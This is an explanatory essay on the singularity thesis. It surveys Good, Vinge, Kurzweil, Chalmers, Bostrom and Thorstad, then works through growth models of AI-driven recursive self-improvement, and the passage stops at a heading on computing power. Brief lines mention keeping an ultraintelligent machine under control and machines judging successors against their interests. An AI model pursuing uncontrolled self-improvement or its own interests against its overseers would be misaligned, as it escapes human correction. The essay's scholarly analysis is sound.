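# The singularity thesis and the claim that AI will soon surpass humans in every field

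## What the thesis claims

The singularity thesis is the claim that machines able to improve their own design will quickly become far more intelligent than humans, with consequences that are hard to foresee. Mathematicians were discussing forms of it by the 1950s, and the name dates from the early 1980s. In recent years, people who run or work at AI companies have predicted that the singularity will happen soon.

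In September 2026 Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer xAI, wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest. He was replying to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had predicted in 2021 that almost every science would turn into a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called that timetable conservative. In *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, Mehta (2026) pointed out that the two men were making different predictions. Chollet expected computing to become a basic tool of every science, which is already happening, while Musk, who did not define "beat", expects machines to outperform people.

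Tao Lin, who works on safeguards for the Claude models at the AI company Anthropic, has given a more careful version. He expects "broadly superhuman AI" in about 1.3 years, or around the end of 2027. People Matters reported that this was his personal forecast, not Anthropic's. Such systems would match or outperform the best human experts in technical, creative and professional work. Physical jobs would be automated later, because robots are scarce and factories need time to build them.

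Claude is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can use this ability to answer questions or write computer code. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score is evidence of how well a system does the tasks in the set, and much of the dispute over Musk's sentence is about whether it is also evidence of ability across a whole field.

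### Four claims in one

The dated claim bundles together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence.
2. The gain feeds on itself, because more capable machines build still more capable ones, and do so faster.
3. The gain reaches every field, including those far from computing.
4. All this happens within a few years.

Someone can accept that machines will surpass people but deny that AI will speed up its own improvement through feedback, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The feedback could also be real within AI research, where much of the work is writing code, but leave fields such as surgery or fiction largely unchanged for decades. Machines might instead surpass people in every field without any feedback, if human researchers kept improving them. And someone who accepts both the feedback and that machines will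 surpass people in every field may still think this will take a century.

In his post, Musk claims that AI will surpass humans in every field and gives a date, but he doesn't explain how this would happen. Older writers did, though they disagreed about the mechanism.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. The newsletter Telling the Future explains that the equations that describe gravity elsewhere no longer make sense there.

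The earliest known use of "singularity" about human history is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam summarised the conversation without quotation marks, so it is unclear how much of the wording is von Neumann's.

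Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam gives it, concerns technology in general. The statistician I. J. Good added the argument about machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how its successors would work, since ultraintelligent machines would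 design all of them.

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces Good's first description of the intelligence explosion to 1959. The causal loop in Good's 1965 paper doesn't imply a date for the explosion. Good separately thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that prediction didn't follow from his argument, which rests on other premises, chiefly that better designers find improvements faster than improvements become hard to find.

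Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its name. By his own later account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces the word in this sense to his short column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first "fling at the Singularity" in print. The column was about the limits of prediction. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He had met the problem as a novelist, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough to keep the world intelligible.

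Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, set out the case at length. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that become superhumanly intelligent in their own right;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
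- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge thought any of these would be enough, and that amplifying human intelligence might well be easier than building pure AI. He explained why progress would then speed up by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

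Vinge thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity is the creation of something smarter than a human, without which the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He also described how the thesis might fail. People would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design, so hardware progress would level off, leaving the world with very powerful machines but none smarter than a human.

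One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* questioned how strict the limit to prediction is, replying that other species get by among humans, often to humans' detriment, with models that cover only the parts of human behaviour they care about. People might likewise draw simple conclusions about minds far beyond their own. This weakens Vinge's claim but doesn't refute it, because someone could know that a superior mind will want resources and still not know what it will invent.

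The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his version of the thesis on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier and cheaper. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, he defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life (Kurzweil, 2005). He expected computers to pass the Turing test, which he took as the sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a human's, by the end of the 2020s, and he placed the singularity in 2045. By then, machines would be redesigning themselves in ever shorter cycles, and unaided humans could no longer follow. However, he expected humans to merge with the technology, so they would not be left behind as they are in Good's version. Nearly two decades later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept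 the 2045 date and added that the word "singularity" is a metaphor, since he does not expect rates of change to become infinite.

These accounts conflict. If Vinge is right that models fail once machines outthink people, Kurzweil has little reason to extend his curve from human-level AI in 2029 to 2045, because those sixteen years come after the models stop working. Kurzweil replies that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. His trend also began long before any machine could design another. By his account, human engineers had steadily lowered the price of computation for over a century, so the trend is no evidence that Good's loop has ever operated. Good's argument doesn't need a smooth curve, since it would hold even if progress had been erratic until the first ultraintelligent machine was switched on.

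### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period (1, 2, 3, 4), while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor (1, 2, 4, 8). Kurzweil illustrates the difference with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. While he is away, seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold, and they cover the lake. The percentage growth rate stayed the same throughout, but each doubling started from a larger amount.

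In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, the total time never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings there are. In the equation, the quantity therefore doubles an unlimited number of times before month 24 and has no finite value at month 24. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and it is the same kind that 1/x has at x = 0, where x is the time left until month 24.

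| Month | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 23 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

All three columns have the same values at month 0 and month 12, so those two measurements alone are not enough to tell which kind of growth is under way. At month 24, the first column is 3, the second is 4, and the third has no value.

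No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic equation must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity, when some limit it omits takes effect. Kurzweil describes exponential growth, and in places "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. Double exponential growth is faster, but both kinds stay finite at every date. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but the process he described, in which each generation of minds creates a more intelligent one "on a still-shorter time scale", is closer to hyperbolic growth. Good's loop could produce exponential, double exponential or hyperbolic growth, depending on how much harder each new design is than the last.

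### How a definition moves a date

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Forecasters differ on how capable such a system must be. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that with AGI a computer can do basically anything a human can do, and that he had predicted in 1999 that it would arrive in 2029.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a human's that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might think for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

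Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. The essay in Telling the Future uses the term only for improvement without human supervision, while other writers also apply it to AI that speeds up a human research team. Under the broader definition, the process can begin years earlier, so a claim that it "has started" is unclear unless the speaker says what role humans still play.

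The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, defines its terms by the human work an AI system could do. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over AI research from humans. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could automate all white-collar work, but the term does not cover physical work.

If Lin's forecast is correct, machines will outdo the best experts at desk work by the end of 2027, and physical jobs will follow only when there are enough robots. The same machines would then meet the TED-AI standard by the end of 2027, but would not meet Kurzweil's wording to Science Friday, taken literally, until some later year that depends on how fast factories make robots. Musk's "beat all fields" has no standard, so two people could look at the same systems at the end of 2028 and disagree about whether he had been right.

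The gap between Kurzweil's own two dates is partly of this kind. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he sets the singularity in 2045, when, he predicts, the machine intelligence created will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, objected in its review, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that the events he predicts for the early 2030s would already seem profound and disruptive, and found no clear reason to wait for the mid-2040s. The date depends heavily on the choice of a billion. Kurzweil says the power of information technology doubles about every year, which is about a thousandfold in ten years. If he had chosen a million instead, the same rate would have put the singularity at about 2035, or somewhat later if growth speeds up along the way, as he expects.

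## The argument from self-improvement

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is two sentences long. He defined an ultraintelligent machine, observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design something better than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design one better than itself. The same goes for the next machine, and the one after that.

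So far the argument gives a series of machines, each better than the last, but it doesn't say by how much. A series can rise for ever and still stay under a ceiling, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's 2012 response to 26 commentaries on his paper, repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted that it would, because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the human brain may cap the gains. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if only Good's conclusion holds, the reason must be some fact about machine design that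 isn't true of teaching.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

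1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His argument could therefore be sound even if Elon Musk's date of 2028 is two hundred years too early. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

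Each premise includes the clause "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them. A critic who heard Chalmers speak, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took the clause to exclude any obstacle, which would make the conclusion trivial. The published paper defines defeaters more narrowly. If machines lacked the ability to design better machines because improvements had become too hard to find, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would fail. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide to stop, or machines might conclude that creating successors was against their interests.

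For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. By 2012 he relied less on evolution, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so their existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily.

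Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible. Simulating a brain more accurately also stops producing more intelligent systems beyond a certain point. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's language models are products of machine learning, so the premise is fairly well supported if AI comes from their successors.

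### The proportionality thesis

Good's intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. Chalmers supported this premise with what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

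Even if every machine designs a more intelligent one, the total gain depends on whether the improvements shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns has the gain halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent. In that case, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow.

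Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. He also saw that the thesis depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 10 percent per generation becomes a fixed amount added each time, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can therefore be rescaled into one on which it fails, so its defenders have to show that their measure matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

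A separate argument supports the "soon after" in the third premise. Machines would run on hardware much faster than brains, so each design cycle should take less time. Chalmers treated this "speed explosion" as logically independent of the growth in intelligence. He also used it as a fallback, writing in 2012 that even if gains in intelligence tailed off, a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would be far beyond any human.

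### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, gave the argument a different form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He replaced the chain of machines with a rate:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which much of it comes from the AI itself. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this part of Bostrom's book, explains that smarter machines then make larger improvements to themselves.

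Suppose that effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. The kind of growth then depends on recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| stays constant | proportional to I | exponential |
| rises in proportion to I | roughly constant | linear |
| falls in proportion to 1/I | proportional to I² | hyperbolic |

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, showed that a linear rise in recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, is enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. Recalcitrance could rise if a system made the easy improvements first and then had to search longer for each new one. Benthall did not consider this argument decisive, because it does not establish that recalcitrance would rise in that way.

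Bostrom argued for the hyperbolic case. He supposed that human effort stays roughly constant while a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, about the historical pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software. If the same effort keeps producing doublings, each unit of improvement must take less effort as the system improves. Once the system also supplies the effort, the effort available rises while the effort needed for each unit falls. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in Bostrom's model then doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

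### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow, so almost everything he says bears on Chalmers's third premise and the denominator of Bostrom's fraction. In his 2022 working paper he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", but in the published version he calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits his arguments better, because he mostly shows that the evidence is missing.

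He first argues that the singularity thesis carries a heavy burden of proof. Exponential or faster growth that continues until machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice would be extraordinary, so it needs correspondingly strong evidence. Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations' 2019 projections show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is an objection to the assumption that proportionality lasts for many generations. Chalmers can answer that he needs only a few dozen generations over several decades, not infinite growth. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest intelligence possible. That is a good reason to believe that intelligence above the human level is possible,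 but it doesn't show how quickly machines would reach it.

Thorstad's second point is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. The productivity of the research behind Moore's law fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and the law held only because spending on that research grew enormously. Thorstad grants that machine researchers might cope better with the growing mass of knowledge that each new specialist has to learn. But he says the shortage of easy discoveries is a feature of the problem, so changing the researcher doesn't remove it.

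If he is right, recalcitrance rises, and gains in intelligence bring less than proportionate gains in the next generation. This is probably his strongest objection, but it also has the best reply. Progress can continue despite falling productivity if effort grows fast enough, which is how transistor counts kept doubling for four decades. Companies had to hire more people to increase that effort, whereas AI that does research would add to the effort each time it improved, and people could run many copies of it. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth already include falling productivity. The dispute is then about whether effort or difficulty grows faster, which can be modelled with equations of research growth.

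His third obstacle is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, speeding up the rest makes the program at most ten times faster. Similarly, a machine that designs chips in minutes still has to wait for someone to mine the materials and build the factory. Experiments also take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time for every agent. Even an agent that always chose the most productive hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster. Luuk built the fixed testing time into the simulation, so the result illustrates the bottleneck but doesn't prove that real research has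 it.

A bottleneck mainly casts doubt on the "soon after" part of the argument. Chalmers allows decades, which is enough time to build factories, so his version can still be right despite delays that would rule out Bostrom's 18 months or a forecast for 2027. A more intelligent designer might also find a method that avoids the slow step. Luuk concedes that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work, and writing and testing software is mostly digital. Even there, training a large model takes computing time, and measurements are needed to establish how much this slows AI research today.

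Thorstad also argues from physical limits. Packing more transistors into the same area requires more energy and produces more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors he discusses are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He infers that any route to better AI will eventually run into such limits. Chalmers agrees that physics sets an upper limit, but he sees little reason to think human brains are close to it, and he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He also counts resource limits among the defeaters, so if an energy shortage halted the process, his conclusion would still be true "absent defeaters", even though there would be no superintelligence. Musk's and Tao Lin's predictions that machines actually will surpass people would be wrong.

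Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power rose exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. The objection targets Bostrom's use of Moore's law as a guide to intelligence. It also applies to Chalmers's argument if most of the gains in AI have to come from hardware.

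The reply to Thorstad's observation is that it depends on the measuring scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, which is the difficulty about scales that Chalmers had already raised. Thorstad's observation still counts against inferring growth in intelligence directly from growth in hardware. It counts less against forecasts based on what systems can do, or on software improvements that get more out of the same chips.

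### How well the two arguments stand up

Chalmers's direct evidence for proportionality is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high after dozens of rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed had no obvious ability to design anything.

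These criticisms are fair, and Chalmers had already conceded much of this. In 2012 he wrote that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He thought the success of his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it. One commentator, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, since each machine in the series must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid, but whether anyone could build such a series is still unsettled.

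Bostrom gives more reasons than Chalmers, and Thorstad goes through them. Three are plausible but too modest. Engineers could simplify a simulated brain soon after building the first one, give a system a whole library to read, or run it on more hardware. Each would bring a quick gain, but none is obviously enough to reach superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be the last missing piece, or that a system might suddenly begin to improve through its own general reasoning, but he offers no evidence for either possibility.

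A contributor to the reading group's discussion, *Superintelligence 6*, pointed out a further problem with the library, which is that an AI that could read very quickly would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models have developed in roughly this way, by training on enormous amounts of text, so reaching human level would no longer bring that particular gain.

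The historical argument is the weakest. Bostrom needs intelligence to have doubled regularly under constant effort. Chip capacity did double regularly, but it isn't intelligence, and the effort was far from constant. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising. If so, Bostrom's own formula wouldn't give even exponential growth with effort proportional to intelligence. Effort could still rise faster than recalcitrance after the crossover, because the number of machine researchers would grow as well as their ability. We can't infer from Moore's law whether it will, since people did the research throughout the period that Bostrom used.

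### Is intelligence one quantity?

The argument from self-improvement assumes that a machine can have more or less intelligence. Many researchers reject that assumption. Some think there are many separate abilities, none of which should be called intelligence, and others accept a general factor in humans but doubt that it applies to machines. François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to a range of tasks and to what the system already knows. Under this definition, which of two machines is more intelligent could depend on the range of tasks. Benthall objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could measure, although his equation treats it as a quantity.

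Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It needs a self-amplifying ability, G, such that systems with more of G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also needs another ability that people care about, H, which rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. If programmers can write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can do the same, programming ability grows rapidly and reasoning improves with it.

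This answers the conceptual complaint, but the link between G and H must now be checked separately for each H. Chalmers finds the link more plausible when H is the ability to do science than when it is the ability to be happy. He adds that the improving system needn't have H itself, provided it gets better at building systems that do. Luuk's distinction between intelligence and knowledge suggests where the link might fail. An agent can become better at choosing which hypothesis to test and still lack the facts that only a test would supply. Musk's claim that AI will "beat all fields" requires the link to hold in every field, so even a runaway improvement in programming would not establish it.

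### Conceptual and empirical premises

Some steps in the argument are true by definition. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one, then it surpasses them at designing machines. An "extendible" method is one that people can improve. A series in which every machine is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the last will pass any finite level. Bostrom's ratio is also true by definition, since recalcitrance means the effort that each unit of improvement requires. No experiment can refute these steps, and they contain no information about how fast AI will improve.

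The other premises are claims about the world. Whether people can build human-level AI, and by an extendible method, depends on facts about brains and engineering. The proportionality thesis and any statement that recalcitrance will stay constant or fall are claims about growth. "Soon after" depends on how quickly machines, factories and experiments can go through each cycle. The link between design skill and other abilities is an empirical claim about correlation, and the absence of defeaters is a prediction about resources, disasters and human decisions.

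Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong, because his two sentences leave open how large each improvement would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the intelligence explosion since the 1990s, later recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further a mind improves by using its gains to improve itself. He called this an open problem.

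## When feedback becomes runaway growth

Whether self-improvement becomes runaway growth depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds. Twenty years after Good's paper, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) modeled this feedback loop mathematically in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The price of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve in two years, and it would fall even faster as more artificial ones were added.

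The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, simplifies this to a sum. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the artificial researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten of them, 3.996 years have passed and computers are about a thousand times as fast. For the eleventh doubling, the researchers would have about 17 hours to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

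In Solomonoff's own version, the date depends on spending. If people spend enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the combined community of people and machines reaches infinite size after roughly four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, so he settled for growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

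### Two conditions for a singularity

Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. He proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity. This happens if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on. There is then no singularity, even if each round multiplies capability enormously. If the times shrink slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first, the total is finite. Capability then reaches infinity within that time even if the gains are only 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because those gains add up to infinity.

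If every round takes at least a month, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many rounds can happen before any date. Growth could still be extremely fast. A system that squares its capability every month goes from 2 to 65,536 in four months, but its capability is finite at every date. Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity, and that a singularity is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because those models leave out the generation time.

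### The research equation

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous. They adapt an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means software efficiency, so if a new method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, A doubles.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
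- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed group of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises, because ideas get harder to find.

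The full equation also has a constant for the productivity of researchers, which a suitable choice of units sets to 1.

When people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI can do all of it. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the computing power that runs them. With C fixed, Jones's equation becomes

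dA/dt = C^λ × A^(φ + λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). If φ + λ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, the growth rate keeps falling, even though AI is doing all the research.

The threshold φ + λ > 1 is the same as λ > 1 − φ. As long as φ is below 1, dividing by 1 − φ gives

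r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The ratio r measures the returns to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency. This doubles the number of AI researchers, which is just enough for the next doubling to take as long as the last. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency and therefore the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner.

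The table shows three cases that start at A = 1 and initially grow at a continuously compounded rate of 100 percent a year.

| Years | φ + λ = 0.5 | φ + λ = 1.0 | φ + λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

If λ is 1, r is about 0.67, 1 and 2 in these cases. After one year, the growth rate has fallen to 67 percent in the slowest case and risen to 200 percent in the fastest.

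Being above the threshold doesn't mean that a singularity is close. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the longest time such growth can take to reach infinity. Starting from A = 1, it is 1/(a(p − 1)) years, where a is the initial annual growth rate and p is the exponent, here φ + λ. With a at 100 percent and p at 1.5, this is two years, as in the table. Lowering either p to 1.05 or a to 10 percent, with the other unchanged, raises it to 20 years.

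The sharp threshold also depends on the form of the equation. Ord shows that dA/dt = A × log A gives double exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, and he notes that Kurzweil preferred this equation for that reason. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would also be faster than exponential, but it would never produce a singularity if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month. A few months of accelerating progress therefore can't show that a singularity is coming.

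### Estimates of the returns to research

Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find amounts to saying that φ is below 1. The evidence for this is strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, citing a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and other economists.

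But r can be above 1 even when φ is well below 1, and Moore's law is an example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, which means that research effort rose about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor count, so r was about 5, but chip development didn't become runaway growth because people did the research.

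For AI software, the estimates are much closer to the threshold. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. They also warned that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

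Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar position in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research, making a software intelligence explosion plausible but not certain. Their estimates draw heavily on a 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so the number of papers that discuss r overstates the amount of independent evidence.

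With hardware held fixed, growth slows if r is 0.9 and is hyperbolic if r is 1.1, but the two values would be hard to tell apart with current data. Ord adds that an estimate of r covers only the range of A that researchers have already observed. Returns could later fall below the threshold or rise above it.

### Computing power inside the research loop

The equation so far leaves out the computing power that experiments need. A million extra AI researchers would be of little use if they were all waiting for the same chips.

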